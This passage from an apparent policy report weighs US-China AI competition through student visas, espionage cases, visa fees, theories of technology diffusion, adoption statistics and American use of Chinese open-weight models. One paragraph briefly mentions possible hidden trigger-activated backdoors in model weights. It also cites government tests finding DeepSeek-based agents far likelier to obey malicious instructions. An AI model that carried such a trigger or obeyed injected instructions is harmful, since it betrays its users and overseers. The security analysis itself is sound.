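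The drop in enrolment will harm research less than its size suggests if universities with less money turned down their weakest applicants, and more if the missing students are those who had good offers from several countries. Enrolment figures don't show which happened, and nobody will know the five-year stay rate of the students who started in 2025 until about 2036.

Other countries were gaining ground well before the recent falls. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of foreign students rose by 85 percent in Canada, 72 percent in Britain and 63 percent in Germany, while it fell by 3 percent in the United States. China still had only about 201,000 foreign students in 2023, a fifth of the American number, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026). Its advantage is the size of its own university system, which overtook America's in 2019 in annual science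 and engineering doctorates. In 2022 it awarded 53,400, compared with 44,700 in the United States, and the American figure includes thousands of Chinese students.

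## Whether to restrict or welcome foreign students

Restrictions on foreign students and researchers are a second form of technology denial, aimed at knowledge instead of goods. US export law already covers some knowledge. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats this as an export to China, and the employer may need a licence. But research intended for publication is exempt, so universities can usually train Chinese doctoral students without a licence. Advocates of tighter visas want to close that gap. Their opponents point out that a student who is refused a visa can still become a researcher elsewhere.

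### Espionage and training a rival's workforce

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has pressed the security argument hardest. In March 2025 its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to six universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, calling the student visa system "a Trojan horse for Beijing". The same month Riley Moore, a West Virginia Republican, introduced a bill to end student visas for Chinese citizens. Supporters of such measures cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work, so even a student with no wish to spy could be pressured to do so.

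The committee reported in September 2025 that Pentagon-funded researchers had published about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners in two years, more than half of them with organisations tied to China's defence industry. Anyone can read a published paper, but collaborators also learn techniques that are never published. Many of those partners worked in China, however, so a ban on students would not have prevented their collaborations.

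American juries have convicted people in a few serious cases. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago in 2013 to study electrical engineering and gathered background reports on eight people for a Chinese intelligence officer seeking recruits in the American defence industry. He received an eight-year sentence in 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. His case matters more for the AI competition, but he took the files as an employee. Tighter control of company data would address that risk more directly than restricting student visas.

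Another argument for restriction, apart from spying, is that American universities teach people who may later work for Chinese competitors, as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, did after his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. But about 83% of Chinese students who earn American science doctorates are still in the country five years later. If the United States turned away 100 such students, it would lose about 83 researchers to stop 17 from leaving with American training. That would help the country only if the average person who left did about five times as much harm as the average person who stayed did good. A founder like Yang might do that much harm, but a consular officer can't identify such a person at 22.

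Chinese companies can also manage without American training. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had been at an American institution.

### The China Initiative and the 2020 proclamation

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, and increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or jobs. *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases in 2021. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted, though some were in China, out of reach of American courts. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the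 University of Tennessee. The department ended the programme in February 2022, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

To measure how much the China Initiative had frightened scientists, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving, though people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. A Stanford centre later reported that departures of such scientists rose 75 percent after the Initiative began, but the pandemic and better jobs in China may have contributed to the rise.

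*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, used CVs and publications to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others before and after US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Hostility also seems to have cut the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent, while there was no measurable loss among researchers in China. This is some of the best evidence that the United States loses talent because of tension with China, but it can't separate the effect of the China Initiative from that of the trade war and other disputes of the period.

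The 2020 proclamation restricting Chinese graduate students with links to military-related institutions came too late for that study to cover. CSET estimated in 2021 that it could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, out of roughly 19,000 Chinese students who would otherwise start graduate degrees in science and technology. The rule is much narrower than Moore's bill, but it is based on where applicants have studied or worked, so it also excludes people with no connection to weapons research.

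### Jobs, pay and university places

Advocates of restriction also want to protect American workers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) called Optional Practical Training (OPT) "a pipeline for cheap foreign labor" in an announcement reproduced in *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). Graduates on OPT are cheaper to employ in one respect, because they and their employers usually pay no Social Security or Medicare tax. On an $80,000 salary, an employer saves about $6,100 a year. Congress could remove that advantage by taxing OPT graduates and their employers like others.

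The Harvard economist George Borjas produced the best-known evidence that foreign graduates lower pay. In a 2005 study, he compared doctoral graduates across fields and years, since foreign students had entered some fields much faster than others. When immigration raised the number of new doctorates in a field by 10 percent, that cohort's earnings fell by about 3 percent. Borjas later attributed about half of this drop to the spread of low-paid postdoctoral jobs. Low pay for researchers helps laboratories but may discourage Americans from going into science.

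Studies have produced mixed results on whether foreign students take university places from Americans. Borjas found in 2004 that foreign students had not reduced the overall number of Americans in graduate school, but that white American men had lost places, particularly at elite universities. Kevin Shih studied the rise and fall of foreign enrolment between 1995 and 2005. He estimated in 2017 that ten additional foreign graduate students led universities to enrol about eight more Americans, because foreign students' fees helped pay for the places. That subsidy comes mainly from master's students.

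Officials have often allocated H-1B visas by lottery, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared companies that won early lotteries with those that lost. They found that an extra H-1B worker largely displaced other workers at the same company and didn't increase its patents. They also found some evidence of lower pay and higher profits.

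Glennon found that multinational companies hire more people abroad when they can't get H-1B visas. In 2004 the annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt companies that relied on H-1Bs much more than others. Glennon compared the two groups, and separately used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. For each visa they were refused, multinationals hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired 0.9. The new jobs went mainly to India, China and Canada. A small company that loses the lottery may hire an American instead, as the study of winners and losers suggests, but a large technology company can often hire the same engineer in Bangalore. Visa limits are therefore a poor way to protect American jobs at the companies that matter most for AI.

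### Founders, laboratories and lost growth

Seventy percent of the American AI companies with the most venture capital have an immigrant co-founder who first came as a student, according to *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2025). Some of those companies would exist anyway with other founders. To account for this, Michel Beine, Giovanni Peri and Morgan Raux (2024) compared master's classes that had gained foreign students for reasons unrelated to entrepreneurship, such as changes in fees. About 150 additional foreign graduates led to one more start-up within five years, and their American classmates founded more companies too.

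Clemens and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the number of foreigners graduating in STEM fields fell by a third and stayed there. The United States would eventually have 6.2 percent fewer highly skilled STEM workers and 11.4 percent fewer with doctorates. Productivity growth would be 3 to 6 percent lower, falling, for example, from 2 percent a year to between 1.88 and 1.94 percent. After ten years, the annual loss would be $240–481 billion according to the paper's abstract, or $220–439 billion according to its introduction. Both ranges depend on earlier estimates of how much STEM workers raise everyone's productivity. The scenario is also more severe than the decline so far at doctoral level, where 16 percent fewer foreigners started in 2025.

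Those who want more openness usually propose making it easier for foreign graduates to stay. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* recommends faster green cards, particularly for computer scientists and engineers, and cites a White House finding that 59 percent of AI-related doctorates in 2022 went to people who weren't US citizens. Faster green cards wouldn't satisfy people worried about espionage, but they would reduce the number of graduates who take their American training home.

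### Fees and limits in late 2026

Courts have blocked several of the Trump administration's restrictions, including the $100,000 H-1B fee of September 2025. The fee mostly spared graduates already in the country. By late February 2026, about 70 employers had paid it for 85 workers (Reuters, *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000*, 2026). In June a federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down as an unlawful tax. Trump nevertheless extended it for another year (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). A second judge, in California, blocked it on 30 September because the agencies had skipped the required procedures (Ramesh, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, 2026). The government has appealed and has asked for the California case to be put on hold. A hearing on that request is due on 14 January 2027 (IANS, *H-1B $100,000 fee case*, 2026).

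A proposed replacement would affect foreign students much more. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge employers $103,265 for every H-1B that counts towards the annual cap, including those for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and non-profit research institutes are outside the cap, so they would not pay. Spread over a visa's first three years, the fee is about $34,400 a year. An AI company can afford that for a star researcher, but a hospital may not be able to afford it for a data specialist. Reuters reported that the rule could be final by the end of 2026.

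In October, DHS proposed charging universities $70,000 per OPT student and another $30,000 for each later period, such as the two-year STEM extension. If a graduate used all three years and then took a company job on an H-1B, the university and the employer would pay $203,265 in total. Public comments closed on 9 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026).

DHS justifies the OPT fees partly as a response to fraud, citing more than 10,000 participants with "highly suspect employers". That is about 3 percent of the total, according to the Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), which argues that the government could bar those employers instead. The institute estimates that the fees would cut participation by 23 to 99 percent. That range is too wide to give much guidance about the size of the effect,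 though even the low end is substantial. The fees would be especially hard to cover for doctoral graduates, 67 percent of whom use OPT, because universities have seldom collected tuition from them that could pay for it.

Another rule would have limited most student stays to four years, less than most doctorates take. Students can now stay as long as they remain in their programme. DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin said this system had "compromised national security", according to Xinhua's *Trump administration to limit international students' stay to 4 years* (2026). Gibson's *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas* (2026) reports that a federal judge, F. Dennis Saylor, struck the rule down on 16 November, having earlier said the security argument bordered on the absurd. The limit never took effect, and two days after the ruling it was unclear whether DHS would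 appeal, according to the Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026).

The government has also revoked about 8,000 student visas since Trump returned to office, the State Department said in January 2026. That is less than 1 percent of foreign students, but the revocations may matter more for the fear they cause. The Korea Times reported that Ted Mitchell, who heads the American Council on Education, was concerned that graduate students partway through their degrees were deciding not to return.

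### How much of the decline is due to policy

Several of these measures never took effect or haven't yet, so they can't have directly caused the fall in enrolment. They may still deter applicants who read about them. In the autumn 2026 survey of universities, 95 percent thought students would probably consider other countries if the government limited OPT.

Some of the declines also began too early for Donald Trump's second-term restrictions to have caused them. The United States issued about 64,000 student visas to Indians in the first nine months of 2024, 38 percent fewer than in the same months of 2023, while Joe Biden was still president. Employers' requests for H-1Bs fell from 794,000 in 2023 to about 344,000 in 2025, but they submitted the 2025 requests in March, six months before the fee. Much of the drop came from a 2024 rule change that stopped companies from improving a worker's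 odds by entering the same person in the lottery several times.

Policy probably deserves more of the blame for the 2025 decline in foreign students. The State Department stopped scheduling student visa interviews for about three weeks from late May, the busiest time of year, and then began checking applicants' social media. Competition from abroad is a less convincing explanation, because two obvious alternatives had also become less welcoming. Canada had capped its student permits in 2024, and Britain had stopped most master's students from bringing their families. Costs and job prospects matter most to master's students, who often borrow heavily and count on an American salary to repay the loan. A weaker market for junior programmers or doubts about OPT would put many of them off even if visas were easy to get. For doctoral students, cuts in research funding are at least as important.

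### A policy aimed at China that falls on India

The security argument is almost entirely about China, but Indians use the work programmes far more.

| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved H-1B workers, 2024 | 71% | 12% |
| People on OPT, 2025/26 | 182,201 | 61,545 |
| Change in student visas issued, 2025 | −57% | −28% |
| Share of reported status terminations, spring 2025 | 50% | 14% |

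The last row comes from 327 cases that the American Immigration Lawyers Association collected after the government ended thousands of students' legal status, which it later restored. People who contacted lawyers may not be typical. Of the main restrictions, only the 2020 proclamation singles out Chinese students. The fees on H-1Bs and OPT make sense as protection for American workers, but they would do little against Chinese espionage.

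The president has also rejected a ban on Chinese students. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in sensitive fields. By August, Trump was offering to admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number now enrolled. He called a ban insulting and said smaller American colleges would benefit from the students, according to hronika.info's *Трамп настаивает на выдаче 600 тысяч виз китайским студентам* (2025). Chinese enrollment has kept falling.

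### Bringing researchers home

China has paid scientists to return since at least 2008, when it started the Thousand Talents Plan. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that the plan's branch for young researchers attracted very good scientists, but generally not the best of their generation. After moving, the recruits published more papers as team leaders than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. American prosecutors treated undisclosed membership of such programmes as a warning sign, which made it riskier to keep ties to both countries and may have pushed some scientists to choose China.

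A later programme, Qiming, has offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000) to experts in fields such as chips, Reuters reported in 2023. In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign science graduates come without a job offer. It may attract few people at first, because most good jobs require speaking Chinese and Chinese graduates are themselves struggling to find work.

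India has offered fellowships to returning scientists for years and pays researchers based abroad to spend a few months at its universities. But it spends only about 0.6 percent of its national income on research, compared with more than 2.5 percent in China, so it has fewer good laboratories to offer. Foreign companies do much more to keep engineers in India. By 2024 they employed about 1.9 million people at over 1,700 technology and service centres there. Pavithran reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, and other large users of the H-1B have moved to expand in India as American visa rules change.

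Losing a Chinese researcher usually damages the American lead more than losing an equally good Indian one. An engineer who goes home to join Google in Bangalore still contributes to an American company, though the taxes, the junior jobs and perhaps a later start-up go to India. A Chinese researcher who goes home is more likely to join a competitor such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, partly because Google and OpenAI don't offer their main AI services in China.

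## Inventing first or adopting widely

Scholars disagree about why countries lose their lead in important technologies. Robert Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, thought that rivals eventually learn the leader's methods. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that the most advanced weapons have become too complex to copy cheaply. Jeffrey Ding thinks a country gains more power by spreading a new technology through its whole economy than by inventing it. These theories lead to different expectations about AI.

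### Learning from the leader

In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) argued that a country rises because it has an advantage over its neighbours, which in modern times is mostly economic or technological. The advantage fades because copying a technology usually costs much less than inventing it. Imitators can adopt proven methods without paying for the failed experiments, and they have fewer old factories to protect. Trade, foreign investment and the leader's own example spread the knowledge. As rivals grow stronger, the leader also has to spend more on defence. Gilpin wrote that governments can slow this process but can't stop it.

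Gilpin's cases begin in antiquity, when German tribes learned Roman military skills and helped bring down the empire. Mongol horsemen acquired Chinese metalworking before they conquered China. Britain led in steam power, iron and textiles, but Germany rose through steel, chemicals and electrical goods, and the United States through cars, electronics and petrochemicals. After 1945, Europe and Japan absorbed American methods within a few decades. Gilpin's weakest example is Greek fire, the Byzantine navy's secret incendiary weapon, which he lists among the technologies no state could keep to itself. In 812 the Bulgarians captured 36 of the tubes that sprayed it and a supply of the liquid, but apparently never used them.

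AI models fit the theory well, since Chinese developers have matched American advances within months. But the United States could still keep a lead of about seven months for years by finding new methods as the old ones spread. Gilpin allowed for this, attributing imperial China's long survival to innovations that usually kept it a step ahead of its neighbours, though he thought ageing societies find this harder because vested interests resist change. He gave no timetable for a leader's decline, so a lag of either seven months or ten years would be consistent with his theory.

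### Fifty terabytes of stolen data

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, accept that copying was once easy. In 1906 Britain commissioned the Dreadnought, a battleship that made all others obsolete. Germany had been building warships for only a little over a decade, and its navy had obstructed research on the turbines such a ship needed. Germany still caught up within about five years, because its steel and chemical companies could apply their civilian skills to armour and shells. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German shells hit their targets almost as often as British ones (2.3 percent compared with 2.45 percent).

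China had far more help when it tried to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including stealth fighter designs. It also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, hired foreign engineers and spent about $22 billion on engine development from 2010 to 2015. Its J-20 fighter still took about 20 years to enter service, in 2017, and then had weak engines and flaws in its stealth design. The J-20 wasn't especially cheap either. Gilli and Gilli put the saving over the F-22 at 14 to 20 percent, although the prices they cite, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent.

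"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" attributes the difficulty of copying advanced weapons to their complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Engineers make many design choices by trial and error and can't fully write down what they have learned. No single person knows the whole aircraft, so hiring a few defectors doesn't help a rival much. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material it had used in its own nuclear warheads in the 1980s.

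The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objected that the Dreadnought had mostly combined existing technologies, and suggested precision-guided weapons as a better comparison. The Chinese example is also out of date. China now builds J-20s in large numbers with its own engines, and two new Chinese tailless combat aircraft appeared in flight in December 2024. Gilli and Gilli never predicted that China would fail, only that it had no cheap shortcut, which matters less to a country that can afford a slower and more expensive route.

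They expected military AI to be hard to imitate as well, because armed forces must experiment for a long time to fit it into ships and aircraft. Their theory fits chipmaking even better. An EUV lithography machine has more than 100,000 parts from hundreds of suppliers, and China is still years from using one commercially. The theory fits AI models less well. A model's weights contain nearly everything needed to run it, whereas a fighter's blueprints leave out much of what its engineers know, so a thief with enough chips could use stolen weights the same day. Training the next model takes experience that nobody has fully written down, but AI researchers publish, change jobs and found companies, so their experience spreads faster than an engine maker's.

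### Mechanics, engineers and programmers

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which almost every industry can use, bring their larger economic gains decades after they first appear, when ordinary companies adopt them. The country that gains most is the one best at training large numbers of competent engineers and connecting them with researchers. Many other accounts attribute economic leadership to dominating the newest industries. Ding supports his argument with evidence from three industrial revolutions.

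- Britain pulled ahead in the early 1800s because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for different trades. France was at least as strong in science.
- Between 1870 and 1914 Germany dominated synthetic dyes and excelled at chemistry, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. American companies spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next, and American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.
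- In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It never did. Ding points to the faster spread of computers through American business and the faster growth of computer science at American universities.

Three cases can't rule out other explanations. Japanese share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and the working-age population soon began to shrink. Both would have held Japan back however well its companies used computers. The theory also covers only some of Washington's concerns. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerned long-term economic growth and applied less to other ways AI could affect national security. A country with the best model could therefore gain an advantage in hacking and still lose what Ding called a "diffusion marathon" in an interview reproduced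 in *China vs. USA* (2026).

Ding's theory favours the United States in AI because of its ability to spread technology, not because of its better models. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* introduces his finding that China is much worse at spreading technology than most people think. When Ding sorted the indicators in a global innovation ranking, China averaged about 14th for innovating and about 47th for spreading innovations. He also found that far more American than Chinese universities had researchers who published at leading AI conferences, which suggests that the United States has a broader base of AI skills.

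That evidence is several years old, and both countries have changed since. More than 500 Chinese universities now offer undergraduate degrees in AI, a subject the education ministry approved only in 2018. The United States is losing foreign master's students, who more often apply AI than invent it. According to Ding's theory, that loss could matter more than the departure of a few famous scientists.

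### AI Plus and what the adoption figures count

China's government explicitly aims for AI to be widely used. It announced a programme called AI Plus in 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for it. Adoption of AI agents and smart devices is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 in areas that include industry, research, consumer goods and public services. The document doesn't specify what these are percentages of. Officials who have to meet the targets may count installations that nobody uses. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to work and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

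Some Americans want to follow China's example in adopting AI widely. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, who asks whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line". CSIS agrees that the two countries are heading in different directions but thinks the contrast between American invention and Chinese adoption hides harder questions, such as how well each country's companies can absorb the technology.

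The available statistics don't show clearly who is ahead. The American figures in the first two rows below come from the Census Bureau, as reported by Fortune in December 2026, and from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Chinese ones come from the industry ministry and the China Internet Network Information Center, whose latest count Tao reported in Global Times. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics.

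| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | 25% of all firms, late 2026 | Over 30% of larger manufacturers, January 2026 |
| People who have used generative AI | 55% of adults aged 18–64, August 2025 | More than 700 million, about half the population, June 2026 |
| Microsoft's estimate of users among working-age people, late 2025 | 28% | 16% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |

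The Census figure gives a two-person bakery the same weight as Walmart. AI use also varies widely between industries, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use it. The Chinese business figure leaves out the whole service sector and small manufacturers, which tend to adopt technology later. China's lead in that row is therefore very weak evidence that its businesses use AI more widely.

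China's 700 million includes anyone who has used generative AI, even for everyday questions. The American survey leaves out children and pensioners. It is also ten months older, which matters because China's count rose from 515 million to 700 million in a year. Microsoft's figures should be the most comparable because it uses one method for both countries, but it infers use from activity on its own products, with adjustments, and probably misses much of what Chinese people do on their phones. Its 16 percent for China is hard to reconcile with the official count, which was already 37 percent of the population in mid-2025.

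What matters most in Ding's theory is how much more each worker produces, and none of these figures measures that. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, and so does an engineer who uses one to redesign a production line. American AI companies earn far more than Chinese ones, which suggests that customers get more value from their products. But Chinese developers also charge much less, so revenue understates how much people use their models.

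### Robots per worker

In 2024, China installed almost nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, but about the same number per factory worker. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new installations, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a summary of Stanford's AI Index. China has roughly 100 million factory workers and the United States has just under 13 million, so each country installed about three robots for every thousand workers.

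Published robot densities can mislead for the same reason. The International Federation of Robotics reported that China had 470 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States. China had about 1.76 million robots at the time, so the figure implies a factory workforce of only 37 million. If the workforce were 100 million, the density would be 176, well below the American level.

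Most industrial robots also repeat fixed movements and need no AI, but China's factories and parts suppliers still give it an advantage in developing AI-controlled robots. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open-weight models are part of this advantage. Companies can afford to install them in factories, warehouses and robots, and the data from those sites can improve later systems. This is plausible for robots, which need examples of physical work that companies can't collect from the internet. But the paper describes a potential gain, and the robot counts don't show how much of it China has achieved.

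### Chinese models inside American products

Some of the adoption in the American figures depends on Chinese technology. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the report found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The report's examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

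The investigation had begun in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) presented the two companies' choices as a threat to critical infrastructure. By July, when the chairmen wrote to DoorDash, they acknowledged that the models could offer competitive capabilities at lower cost, according to the committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

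The security risk depends on how a company uses the model. A company that sends questions to a service in China also sends its data there, while one that runs downloaded weights on its own servers keeps its data. The weights could still contain a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, and nobody can reliably check for one. No one has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has planted such a trigger. Ordinary weaknesses are better documented. In September 2025, US government testers at CAISI found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions. This finding is a good reason to keep such agents away from power stations, but it is weak evidence that the developer sabotaged the model.

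The economic benefits go largely to the American users. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, Slashdot reported in July. The chief executives of the crypto company Coinbase and the start-up Lindy have publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs. Some of the Chinese models' capability may have come from the United States. On 22 July a White House official said that Moonshot might have used a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

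On Ding's theory, this is good for the United States, because a cheap model helps AI spread through the American economy wherever the model came from. But American AI developers lose sales or have to lower their prices. If the country's lead depends on frontier research, their lost income hurts the country too. A ban would protect that income by making AI more expensive for everyone else.

Chinese models could give Beijing influence if users came to depend on future releases, though many American companies could switch to another model fairly quickly. Composer 2 would be harder to replace because its developers built it by training Kimi further. A good supply of American open models would reduce this risk without forcing anyone to give up a Chinese one. A committee aide quoted by Slashdot said the investigation was also looking at whether the United States had an adequate strategy for producing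 its own open models.

The case for Chinese influence is stronger in countries with no leading AI developers of their own. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* describes China's approach as "soft power as a download". One of its examples is AfriqueQwen-14B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. Singapore's national AI programme also adopted Qwen in 2025 as a base for its Southeast Asian language model, earlier versions of which were built on American models. Chinese models tend to give answers that match Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan, and some of this tendency may survive the extra training. Chinese developers also gain a reputation and a community of programmers who know their tools. But Alibaba earns nothing from the downloads. China's influence would be stronger if these users also rented Alibaba's cloud services or bought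 Huawei's chips, but Huawei has few chips to spare.

### A market with two leaders

Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, expects no single winner. He argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that an advantage in one part of AI doesn't automatically carry over to others. American companies could keep the lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly weaker technology around the world and put AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. Kahl called this an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity, and thought the United States would have to prepare for a long competition while working with China on shared risks. The article develops an argument from the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, in which Kahl and Mitre distinguished five contests, including those to invent, to bring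 AI into the economy and into national security organisations, and to shape the technology that other countries use.

In January 2026, just after President Trump had agreed to sell H200 chips to China, Kahl warned that the sales could help bring about this division. Few of the chips have reached Chinese companies, yet those companies' models have spread widely, including in the United States, so the H200 decision seems to have mattered less to this outcome than he feared.

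Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) predicts a different division, between hardware and software. Governments can count and stop chips, so the world would split into two chip industries with separate standards and duplicate infrastructure, but AI models would still move between them. Caixin Global calls this the worst of both arrangements, because everyone pays for the duplication and neither government gets the security it wants. It blames Washington for making its supply-chain coalition a test of loyalty, and Beijing for building an international AI organisation to speak for developing countries.

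American companies' use of Qwen and Kimi supports Caixin Global's view of software. The hardware split is less complete, since Chinese developers still train models on Nvidia chips, but it is growing. Open-source software for running models already supports DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Huawei systems, Tao reported. Customers who can get the Huawei chips can therefore run a Chinese model without any American hardware.

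Kahl's division would last only if leads in different parts of AI stay separate. If the models that write software also learn to control robots well, the American lead in models could extend to factories. But if robots improve mainly by practising real work, China's factories will give its companies an advantage that better chatbots can't easily offset.
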